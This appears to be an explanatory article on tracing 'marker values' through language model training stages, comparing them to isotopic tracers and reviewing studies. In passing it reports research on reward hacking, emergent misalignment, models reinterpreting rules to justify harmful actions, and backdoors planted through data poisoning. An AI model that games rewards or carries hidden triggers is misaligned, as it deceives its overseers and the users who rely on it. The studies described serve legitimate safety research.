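# Using inserted marker values to trace what language model training keeps and overwrites

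## Training stages, dispositions and the idea of a tracer

A marker value is a harmless, arbitrary disposition that a developer trains into a language model to measure how much of it survives later training. Such a measure is useful because developers train models in several stages, and some now try to teach values in an early one, before the model can hold a conversation. The later stages change the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If a developer teaches honesty early and the finished model is honest, the developer can't tell from looking at that model whether the early training lasted or was lost and the later stages taught honesty again.

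Published results give no general answer about what later training keeps and overwrites. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The lead disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted ordinary papers and web pages into the training of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that 89% of the average effect remained after all later stages. However, they measured the probability the model assigns to a text it has been trained on, which is very different from a value. A marker study would apply the second experiment's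 careful tracking of inserted material to the kind of question the first raised, whether a trained value survives later training.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence of training stages for a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Their pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources, scientific PDFs and other material.

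Midtraining keeps the same training signal as pretraining but changes the data. For Olmo 3, it meant 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to a reported OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. Here, midtraining means further training on documents, after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. In practice the boundary with post-training is not strict, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in their midtraining mix.

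Post-training turns this predictor of documents into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example conversations, again by next-token prediction, with the loss commonly computed only on the assistant's turns. Preference optimisation comes next, commonly in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model from drifting far from it.

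In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer assigns each a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be another model that imitates human preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a check with a definite outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL method, draws several answers to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. It therefore does not directly strengthen or weaken a disposition that all the answers in a group share, or one that has no bearing on the score. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting training data, used groups of eight answers on Olmo 3.

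The stages also differ in learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. In the *WildTrace* runs, it was 80 times higher in SFT than in DPO or GRPO. If SFT erased more of a marker than RL did, the difference might therefore reflect step size as much as the kind of training signal.

Experiments of this sort often use low-rank adapters (LoRA) and replay data. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, built from pairs of narrow matrices. Replay data are samples of earlier training material, mixed into a new stage so that the model keeps its existing abilities.

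### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's choices across many cases, including ones unlike its training data. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* uses "preferences" in much this sense, to describe how models reliably pick some tasks and outputs over others. It also reports that a model can adopt personas with radically different preferences, so any measurement of a disposition has to hold the prompt and persona fixed.

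The phrase "across many cases" matters because one set of choices can fit several dispositions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then went through SFT on identical conversations about cheese. The cheese preferences fit both values, but in new domains the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

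A model can know and endorse a rule without reliably following it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which the model assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by the rules of a charter or for maximum profit. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit recommended the same crew. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced that to 13%. Yet in ordinary chat both versions knew the charter's clauses about equally well and endorsed them at similar rates, so a quiz about the charter would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

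A style is different again because it affects the wording whichever option the model chooses. A model that has picked up nautical phrases may still book the train. The simplest safeguard is to extract the choice from the response and score only that. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues show that what a model writes and what it does can change in opposite directions. They trained models on documents about a fictional version of Anthropic's model Claude that never games its reward. In the largest model of one series, the rate of gaming fell from 4.7% to 3.5%, while explicit reasoning about reward in its working notes rose from 0.5% to 2.2%.

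### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues inserted that disposition by synthetic document fine-tuning, also the obvious way to insert a marker. The developer writes a short description of a fact, rule or character, and a language model expands it into thousands of varied documents that treat the description as common knowledge. The target model then trains on them by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The variety comes from the template, for which Brazilek and Tidmarsh drew at random from lists of 50 institutions, 40 domains, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning.

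The documents of Hu and colleagues discuss a behaviour without demonstrating it, so any change in the model's choices must come from description alone. Baines and colleagues included demonstrations by default, and the effect on the rules concerned weakened when they replaced the demonstrations with descriptions of equal length. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training on such documents often, but not always, implants what they count as genuine belief. A marker study must therefore confirm that the marker is present before measuring how much of it is lost.

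### The tracer principle

Long before language models, physiologists faced the same problem as with the honest model, because the total amount of a substance can stay constant while its individual molecules are replaced. Their solution goes back to 1911, when Ernest Rutherford challenged the chemist George de Hevesy to separate radium D, a radioactive form of lead, from a large stock of ordinary lead. In *Some applications of isotopic indicators*, de Hevesy (1944) recounts that he failed for almost two years and then decided to make use of the failure. Because radium D could not be separated from lead, it would go wherever the lead went. If a chemist adds a million units of radioactivity to a gram of lead and puts the lead through any series of operations, a fraction that shows one unit must contain a thousandth of a milligram of the original lead.

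In 1923 de Hevesy applied the method to bean plants. He let the roots absorb labelled lead, then added an excess of ordinary lead to the solution. Much of the labelled lead came out of the plant, although botanists had assumed that ions taken up by a root did not travel back out. Most other ions displaced far less of it. Measuring total lead could not have revealed the exchange, because it does not distinguish the lead already in the plant from the lead added later.

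The standard calculation assumes a steady state. In *Tracing metabolic flux in vivo*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) compare this to a water tank whose level stays constant as long as inflow equals outflow, however fast the water flows. To find the rate, the experimenter infuses tracer at a known rate *F* and waits until the ratio of tracer to ordinary substance reaches a plateau *E*. The ordinary substance enters at a rate of *F*/*E*. For example, if the infusion rate is 2 micromoles a minute and the plateau is 0.25, the ordinary substance enters at 8 micromoles a minute.

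A tracer works only if the body treats it like the ordinary substance, the dose does not disturb the system, and the experimenter can tell the tracer from the background. Each condition has a counterpart in training.

The hardest condition to meet is that later training must act on the marker as it acts on the values the developer cares about, such as honesty. Harris (1950), in *The XXXVIII Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, described tracer elements as chemically identical to the ordinary ones but physically different, and their chemical identity guarantees equal treatment. A marker value has no such guarantee, because its content differs from that of honesty. Post-training data may hold thousands of examples that bear on honesty and none that bear on the marker. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal compassion partly because ordinary post-training does little to address it, which makes the effect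 of added data easier to see. But this choice leaves open whether honesty would have faded at the same speed. A control arm, meaning a model given the same training without the marker data, cannot settle this because it shows only what happened to the marker.

A tracer should leave the system undisturbed, so the marked model should behave like the control arm apart from the marker. Developers can test this directly, and some doses fail the test. Hu and colleagues noticed that their document-trained models wrote correct code less often and reached lower scores in later RL. Dispositions can also spread to other topics. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted related answers less as the topics grew more distant, but it still affected a separate task on gender bias. Physiologists keep the dose as low as their instruments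 allow, and the 2016 review by Kim, Suh and colleagues, *Applications of stable, nonradioactive isotope tracers in in vivo human metabolic research*, gives a usual ceiling of 0.10 for the plateau ratio. Hu and colleagues used 92 million tokens for one set of documents and 150 million for the other, and they list that volume as a limitation. A more sensitive detector permits a smaller dose. Banaei and colleagues, who could read token probabilities directly, replaced only 0.135% of the tokens in one training stage.

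**A measurable background.** About 6.6% of natural glucose already contains a heavy carbon atom, so a physiologist takes a sample before the infusion and subtracts it. In language model training, a reading taken before the insertion is not enough, because the background changes as training continues. Banaei and colleagues therefore compared their model with a twin trained on the same data in the same order, minus the inserted documents. Scientific papers held out as matched partners for the inserted ones were also more probable under the main model, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a logarithmic unit of probability), evidently because other papers from the same field had made the whole field more probable. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than these partners. Without the partners, much of the general rise would have looked like a trace of particular documents. An invented world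 like that of Baines and colleagues also helps, since pretraining contains nothing about it.

The analogy fails for the steady state. The data change between training stages and the learning rate changes within them, so no plateau forms and *F*/*E* has no counterpart. A single dose followed over time fits better, because its decline can yield a half-life. Even then, a labelled atom that leaves the root can still be counted in the solution, whereas a marker that disappears from behaviour may be gone or may remain in the weights. Compartment models can represent the latter possibility.

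### An imagined study

No established protocol exists for tracing marker values. The method combines parts of experiments run for other reasons: the twin model and held-out comparisons of Banaei and colleagues, the invented world and replay data of Baines and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues' practice of measuring after insertion and again after post-training.

Suppose a developer chooses as a marker a preference for transport by water when two options are otherwise equal. A language model writes 20 million tokens of reports, letters and articles about a fictional assistant with this preference. The developer midtrains one copy of a model on them, mixed with an equal amount of replay data. A second copy, the control, receives the same replay data and 20 million tokens about the same journeys that express no preference. Both copies then go through identical SFT, DPO and RL. After each stage,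 the developer presents 1,000 new choices (a school trip, a load of grain, a house move), swaps the order of the options in half of them, and records which option the model makes more probable. All the choices are in plain text, without chat formatting, so that the developer doesn't mistake a change of format for a change of disposition. Retention is the marked model's lead over the control in how often it favors water transport, divided by that lead just after insertion. The figures below are invented.

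| Measured after | Marked model chooses water | Control arm chooses water | Lead | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 82% | 30% | 52 points | 1.00 |
| SFT | 63% | 34% | 29 points | 0.56 |
| DPO | 60% | 35% | 25 points | 0.48 |
| RL | 60% | 38% | 22 points | 0.42 |

Most of the loss happens during SFT. During RL the marked model's score does not change, and retention drops only because the control arm drifts towards water for reasons unrelated to the marker. With 1,000 choices, each lead has a standard error of about two points, so the drop from 25 to 22 could easily be chance, but the drop from 52 to 29 is too large for that. The standard error covers only the sampling of test cases. To measure variation between training runs, the developer would have to retrain both copies with the data in a different order.

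## Choosing a marker value

The imagined study's preference for water transport is easy to understand but would make a mediocre marker. Pretraining data contain a great deal about ships and trains, and post-training data probably contain travel advice that favours one or the other. In the invented figures, the share of water choices in the control arm rose from 30% to 38%. A developer can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the marker more carefully before generating any documents.

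### What a marker needs

A good marker is a value that untreated models rarely show and that later training neither rewards nor penalises. It is also harmless, allows many test cases, can be scored by a program, and has little connection with the values a model already holds.

A low starting rate leaves room for a rise and makes it likely that any later sign of the disposition comes from the marker data. Experiments on subliminal learning show how much the starting rate matters. In these experiments, a teacher model with some preference, usually for an animal, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on the numbers acquires the preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found that this also works for politicians. A student from the Qwen family of open models named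 Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on a neutral teacher's output, and in about 78% after training on the output of a teacher that favoured Trump. The paper reports this change as a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. A rise from 0.6% to 78% would have given only 6.4, though it is nearly as large in percentage points. When a test offers two options, an even split replaces the low starting rate, since the untreated model then has no preference and its score can move either way.

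If later training rewards or penalises the marker, the developer's measurement will reflect what the post-training data happen to contain, not how much training overwrites in general. The developer can check for this in advance by counting the preference pairs in which exactly one answer expresses the marker value. For a good marker, that count should be near zero. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used a language model to label the values expressed in four public preference datasets. They found 31,483 pairs in which exactly one answer expressed honesty. That answer was preferred in 14,286 pairs and rejected in 17,197. DPO on these data would therefore both reward and penalise an honesty marker thousands of times.

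Refusal training is a less obvious kind of penalty. Van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen model refused to answer 20–25% of questions about politicians before it acquired a preference, and fewer afterwards. The rise in its score therefore reflects both a stronger preference and fewer refusals.

Harmlessness matters partly because a developer may want to run the marker in a model close to the one it will release, and partly because training a model to have merely off-putting dispositions can affect its behaviour on unrelated matters. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes in music, architecture and the like. None of these answers was harmful, yet the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on a standard set of unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts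 and with the same force, caused notably less misalignment. A model that learns to recommend the worse of two harbours may also learn that it is the kind of assistant that gives bad advice, so the two options in a marker should be equally respectable.

Having many test cases reduces sampling error and distinguishes a disposition from a memorised answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses 55 candidate animals and 50 questions with one-word answers, but all the questions ask for the model's favourite animal. A preference between two kinds of option can instead be tested in thousands of situations that differ in substance.

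Scoring answers with a program avoids the noise of human or model judges. Arora and colleagues asked people to check the labels on 100 examples of each value. They confirmed "violence" 99% of the time but "empathy" only 38% of the time, probably because people expect empathy from every chatbot and notice it only when it is unusually strong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes scoring an animal preference by searching the answer for the animal's name and its synonyms. The program still needs a category for answers that name nothing suitable. In the animal experiments of van der Weijden and colleagues, the share of valid answers from Qwen fell from about 99% to about 50% after the model acquired a preference, so a score based only on valid answers would have missed a large change in behaviour.

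The last property is orthogonality. A marker is orthogonal if inserting it does not change the model's other measured behaviour, and if training aimed at that behaviour does not change the marker. This is the hardest property to secure, and no one can establish it just by thinking about the marker's content.

### Four kinds of marker

The candidates fall into four rough groups, and none of them is best on every count.

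| | Arbitrary preference | Rule from an invented world | Real value that post-training neglects | Habit of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in untreated model | Near zero, or an even split | Near zero | Often substantial | Often high |
| Reward or penalty later | Rare | Rare, unless the rule resembles a real one | Little, but not none | Constant |
| Harmless | If the options are equally good | Yes | Usually | Yes |
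| Test cases | Many for a choice, few for a favourite | Many | Many, but slow to write | Any prompt |
| Scored by program | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Link to existing values | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate, through tone and persona |

An arbitrary preference does well on nearly every criterion, but the criteria don't cover its weakness, which is that it is so unlike honesty that its half-life may be a poor guide to honesty's. A real but neglected value, such as compassion for animals, is much closer to what developers care about. However, models express such a value to different degrees before it is inserted, and a judge has to grade the answers.

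A rule from an invented world, such as the trading charter of Baines and colleagues, gives a definite answer and does not appear in the pretraining data. However, the model has to learn about the world before it can apply the rule. If it later breaks the rule, it may have lost the disposition to follow it or forgotten the facts the rule depends on, so the developer has to test the model's knowledge of those facts separately.

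Habits of style are the easiest markers to score but the hardest to trace, because SFT trains the wording of every answer, whatever its topic. A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations meant to teach good traits, and the model also picked up their mannerisms, such as opening by agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise. When the team removed the examples with such openings and retrained, the habit fell only from 52% of answers to 41%, so most of it evidently came from somewhere else. Mannerisms also spread to questions where they don't fit. In an early attempt to teach the model when to ask for clarification, every example was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" A style marker could serve as a contrast to another kind of marker, but not as a stand-in for a value.

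For a first study, the most promising marker value is an arbitrary preference between two equally good options in an invented setting. Such a preference is easy to score, the model should have no existing preference between the options, and it has very little to learn about the setting.

### How a trivial preference can carry a broad value

A marker that looks trivial may still affect a model's broader values. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on identical conversations about cheese, and one ended up with a general preference for affordable things while the other ended up with pro-American political views. They designed the experiment to demonstrate model spec midtraining, which trains a model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave, before fine-tuning it on conversations. The conversations leave open which principle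 the model should learn, and the documents are meant to supply it.

Both copies started as Llama 3.1-8B, a base model from Meta that had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues published the 6,400 documents for the American copy, which include surveys, product reviews, podcast transcripts and audit reports. Of these, 1,600 cover what makes a cheese American, 1,400 cover how the assistant talks about its preferences, 1,400 cover its "core nationalistic philosophy", 1,200 cover the American cheeses it likes and 800 cover the foreign ones it dislikes.

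In the shared conversations, the assistant prefers, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The tests covered subjects that those conversations did not, such as fashion for the affordability copy and economic and cultural questions for the American one. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Other copies that received the documents and general instruction training but no cheese conversations generalised less, so training on cheese had strengthened opinions about economics and culture.

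Suppose a developer had used the preference for American cheese as a marker and tested only the model's cheese preferences. The marker would have looked harmless and narrow while the model acquired a political outlook. Later training on political neutrality might then have weakened the cheese preference too, and the developer would have attributed the loss to ordinary forgetting.

The experiment shows that when documents explain a preference, later training on the preference can bring out the explanation. It does not show that a liking for cream cheese leads to nationalism on its own, because the documents state the nationalism outright. The practical rule is to give no reasons for a marker value. Li and colleagues provide further support for this rule by comparing Model Specs built on the same five safety rules. A model trained on the bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions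 in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed subrules cut it only to 12%. Explanations help a model extend what it has learned to new cases, which is desirable for real values but unwanted in a marker.

Two traits can become linked because they belong to the same character, even when there is no other reason to connect them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on documents about a fictional character that likes owls and acacia trees. Neither preference appeared in the models' answers afterwards. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers in which the favourite animal is the owl, and the models began to prefer acacias as well. Across three such characters and both models, the trait that was not directly trained appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. When one of the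 models was trained to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls, it preferred acacias in only 0% and 9% of answers.

The links also formed chains. When a second set of documents linked acacias to a third trait, training on owls made that trait appear in every answer, even though no document mentioned it together with owls.

These rates come from ten questions per trait, each sampled ten times. The instructions for generating the owl documents also specified that the two preferences go together, so that a character without one lacks the other. Traits that only happen to occur in the same document may be linked more weakly. Still, the fictional assistant in a set of marker documents should have as few traits as possible besides the marker. The result also means that a marker's rate can be 0% after insertion and rise later, when training strengthens a trait linked to it.

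### Side effects have to be measured

Leaving out reasons and extra traits reduces the risk of side effects but does not eliminate it. Arora and colleagues looked for side effects across 15 values, ranging from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. For each value, they collected pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value, then used DPO to train eight open models to prefer that answer. They then had each model write 6,360 responses on political topics and labelled the values in them.

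Unsurprisingly, training for creativity also increased innovation, and training for justice also increased fairness. Other effects would be hard to guess from the name of the value. On average, training for each of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more validating towards the user. Models refused harmful requests more often after training for honesty or legality and less often after training for deception or violence, but refusals fell most after training for creativity. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

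The size of these effects is uncertain. The tests of refusal and human-like language used models that had received both the DPO training and a prompt to express the value. In models that already had some post-training, the DPO training alone raised the average rate of the target value from about 3% to about 4%, while the prompt alone raised it to between 16% and 54%. Much of the side effect in those models may therefore come from the prompt. The tests also lacked a comparison model trained on pairs chosen without regard to values, so an effect common to all 15 could come from the datasets in general. Even so, "creativity" had the worst effect on refusals despite sounding like a safe choice, which is reason enough to measure orthogonality rather than assume it.

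Reading the marker documents is no substitute for testing how they change the model, because a developer who finds nothing suspicious has learned very little. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, most with only about 150 example exchanges. When machine learning researchers examined 64 datasets, they correctly identified a behaviour that the data induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model did so in 86%. The search selected for surprising effects, so it doesn't show how common they are in documents written for another purpose.

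Effects between the marker and other behaviours have to be measured in both directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) changed models' behaviour by adding a learned direction to their internal activations, and recorded how pushing each of 67 behaviours affected the others. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, with pushing one behaviour moving a second more than pushing the second moved the first. Steering is not training, but the same kind of table would suit a marker study, with one row showing how the marker affects each other behaviour and one column showing how training on each of those behaviours affects the marker.

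An average over behaviours can also be misleading. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of one model and 92 of another with the models they started from. Fine-tuning tended to make the first model behave worse on disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, but it made both models safer on copyright on average.

Testing a fixed list of behaviours can reveal only effects on those behaviours. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for others in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They gave a language model about 20 pairs of responses from two models to related prompts and had it propose a difference between them. A second model then scored new responses for that difference without knowing which model wrote them, and a statistical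 correction held the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. To test the method, they told one of two identical models to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in all four runs for each of 36 personas, using prompts on other topics. Ideally, comparing a marked model with its control arm would reveal the marker and no other differences. However, a persona instruction changes behaviour strongly, so finding no other differences would be better evidence against large side effects than against small ones.

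### A pair of opposite markers

A developer can improve on the comparison with a control arm by inserting a marker in one model and its opposite in another. Suppose the developer invents a coast whose harbours come in pairs, one to the north of the other, with the same depth, fees and distance from the cargo's destination. The north arm is a model trained on documents describing a fictional shipping assistant that books the northern harbour when either would do. The documents give no reason for this choice and describe no other trait. The south arm trains on the same documents, except that the assistant books the southern harbour.

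The test cases use harbours that don't appear in any document. One might read: "A grain ship can unload at Ostrel or at Tavrin, which lies further south. Depth, fees and onward distance are the same. Which harbour should it use?" The developer assigns the names at random, varies their order and the cargo, and uses a program to record which harbour the model gives a higher probability.

Let *n* be the rate at which the north arm chooses the northern harbour after some stage, *s* the rate at which the south arm does so, and *c* the rate in a control arm with no preference. The north arm leads the control by *n* − *c*. The south arm leads it in the other direction by *c* − *s*. Adding the two leads gives

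(*n* − *c*) + (*c* − *s*) = *n* − *s*

and the control drops out. If later training makes every model favour northern harbours by another five points, *n* and *s* both rise by five and the difference stays the same. The developer calculates retention as before, with this difference in place of the lead over the control. The figures below are invented.

| Measured after | North arm chooses north | South arm chooses north | Difference | Midpoint | Retention |
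|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 80% | 24% | 56 points | 52% | 1.00 |
| SFT | 75% | 39% | 36 points | 57% | 0.64 |
| DPO | 76% | 44% | 32 points | 60% | 0.57 |
| RL | 77% | 47% | 30 points | 62% | 0.54 |

The difference between the arms shows that a little over half of the marker remains. Either arm's scores are misleading on their own because the midpoint has drifted ten points north. The north arm falls only from 80% to 77%, so it appears to have kept nearly everything, while the south arm's choices of the southern harbour fall from 76% to 53%, so it appears to have lost nearly everything.

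A pair of markers is also more precise than a single marker. With 1,000 test cases per arm, the difference between the two marked models has a standard error of about two points, about the same as the difference between one marked model and a control. But the initial signal is 56 points instead of 28, so the relative error is half as large. A single marker would need about four times as many test cases to reach the same precision.

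Drift cancels exactly only when it moves both arms by the same number of points. An arm at 97% cannot rise another five points, which is one more reason to choose options between which an untreated model splits evenly. Subtraction also hides any effect the two arms share. Both train on many documents about shipping, and if this makes both worse at writing code, comparing them will not show it. Finding side effects still requires a third arm, trained on documents about the same harbours that express no preference. The north arm might also come to favour northern countries or northern cooking, so the developer should test a few such choices.

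Linked traits are a harder problem because their effects do not cancel. If the documents portray the shipping assistant as unusually polite, later training in politeness could strengthen the northern preference in the north arm and the southern preference in the south arm. The difference between the arms would then grow, making retention look better than it is. Prompting is a simple way to check for such links before any post-training begins. Hahm and colleagues found that prompting a model to show one of two linked traits was enough to bring out the other in 45% to 56% of answers. A developer can likewise instruct each newly marked model to be polite, then cautious, then cheerful, and see whether its choice of harbour changes.

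## Running several markers in one training run

A pair of opposite markers takes two training runs and measures retention from only one insertion point. To compare late pretraining, midtraining and SFT as places to teach a value, a developer could repeat the pair at each stage, but would have to rerun the later stages every time. Inserting several markers in one run reduces this repetition and makes the comparison fairer, because all the markers go through the same later training. Each insertion point needs a different marker, because if the developer inserted the harbour preference in both midtraining and SFT, a northern leaning in the finished model could come from either.

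Physiologists handle the same problem with several isotopes. In *Sotagliflozin Decreases Postprandial Glucose and Insulin Concentrations by Delaying Intestinal Glucose Absorption*, participants ate a breakfast and a lunch with the same composition, each including 75 grams of glucose in a drink. Part of the breakfast glucose carried one isotopic label and part of the lunch glucose another, so the researchers could tell the two apart in the same person's blood. They measured a second group only after lunch, in case breakfast distorted the lunch results.

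The number of labels that can be used together is limited. According to *Measuring Post-transfusion Recovery and Survival of Red Blood Cells*, researchers can follow up to three populations of red blood cells in one recipient by attaching different densities of biotin, a vitamin, to the cells, but too much biotin is associated with faster removal of the cells. Using several markers in one training run likewise increases the total dose.

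The analogy is weaker in another respect, because two marker values differ in content and one may simply be easier to forget.

### Ten experiments in one run

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides the best evidence that one run can hold many insertions. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten experiments during a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, and repeated the run for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. Different experiments added invented facts, mathematics problems, benchmark answers, strings for measuring memorisation, or backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 15 days on eight H100 processors, so ten separate runs would have taken 150 days.

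Bordt and Pawelczyk found that this model performed about as well overall as a twin with the same initial weights and the same training data apart from the insertions. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the twin scored 55.51% and the model with the experiments scored 55.15%, a gap small enough to be chance. The loss on unseen text was 2.6088 for the twin and 2.6100 for the model with the experiments. However, 2.6 billion of the 3.7 billion changed tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the training data, so the more unusual material made up only about 0.55% of the data.

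Five of the experiments repeated earlier work, and all five reproduced its main findings:

- Benchmark answers in the training data raised scores on the same questions, by about one point after 4 repetitions and 19 points after 144. Further training removed much of the effect.
- Among strings planted to measure memorisation, rare tokens were the easiest to detect.
- The model completed texts word for word even though the exact wording never appeared in its training data.
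- Backdoor examples in 0.1% of the data taught the model to repeat its prompt whenever the trigger appeared.
- The loss on a batch of text fell sharply just after the model trained on it, then largely returned to its previous level.

Three other experiments were new, including one that adjusted the amount of inserted text as training went on. Bordt and Pawelczyk present no results for the remaining two.

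These replications found the same kinds of effects as the original studies, but sometimes of different sizes. For example, the model completed word for word 74.4% of the texts it had never seen, compared with about 40% in the original study. The difference may well come from using a newer model, but one experiment could also have influenced another. That possibility matters for a marker study because retention is a ratio of effect sizes.

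### Testing for interactions

Two experiments interact if the data for one change the result of the other. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe such interference as a central threat to studies based on a single run, because everything inserted acts on the same weights. Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a way to look for it before the main run begins, which they call continual pretraining dependence testing. It works as follows:

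1. Take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model, and measure the outcome of every experiment on it. For the invented facts, the outcome is accuracy on questions about them.
2. Train the checkpoint for 100 more steps, replacing about 1% of the data with material from one experiment.
3. Measure every outcome again and enter the changes as one row of a table.
4. Return to the original checkpoint and do the same for each of the other experiments. The diagonal of the table then contains each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other cells contain its effects on the rest.
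5. Add a row for a short run with the material from all the experiments at once, and compare it with the diagonal.
6. To estimate the noise, train the checkpoint for 2,000 steps with nothing inserted and measure the outcomes every 100 steps. A change counts as real only if it exceeds the full range of those 20 readings.

Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the test on ten benchmarks, where they expected to find interactions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, in this model or in larger ones with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They had to leave out the word-for-word completion experiment because it depends on keeping certain texts out of the whole run, which 100 extra steps cannot reproduce.

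The test can miss interactions even between experiments it covers. Let *a*(B) be the score on marker A after training on the data for marker B alone. Each off-diagonal entry in the table is *a*(B) − *a*(nothing), but the developer needs to know whether *a*(A and B) equals *a*(A). *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an interaction that the off-diagonal entries could miss, in which poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The row for all the data together could reveal such an interaction, but not which experiments caused it, and opposite interactions could cancel out.

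Other interactions appear only in post-training, which the test does not include. For example, the table would have shown only zeros for the linked owl and acacia preferences that Hahm and colleagues studied, because neither preference appeared until later fine-tuning on owls brought out both.

Markers that do not affect each other can also respond differently to the same later training stage. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning on helpfulness lowered a midtrained model's compassion for animals to 1.12 standard deviations below the untrained base model's. After fine-tuning on coding, the score did not differ significantly from the base model's. A marker close to helpfulness might therefore fade faster than one close to coding, even if the table showed no interaction between them.

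Values are also more likely to interact than the facts, strings and skills that Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted. They advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour, and value markers all target the model's choices. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures how training on one trait shifts others, using 24 traits and three models. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on neutral data shifted traits about half as much as fine-tuning on a different trait typically did. Some apparent interactions between two values may therefore be partly an effect of any further training. A developer can allow for this by adding a row for neutral documents to the table.

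A more direct check is to train some of the separate models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. They then trained three more models, each with only one of these categories, and found that each behaved like the combined model on its own category. This check covers a full pretraining run, but the extra models use up much of the computation saved by combining the markers, and the results again concern memorised text.

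### Canaries and watermarks

Simpler kinds of inserted marker are already in use. A canary is a distinctive string that researchers plant in training data to measure how much a model memorises. A data watermark is a similar addition that lets the owner of documents check whether a model was trained on them.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added a random string to a set of documents and compared the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. If the model had never seen the documents, its loss on the inserted string would not be systematically lower than on the others. The comparison therefore needs no control arm, and the developer can set the false alarm rate in advance.

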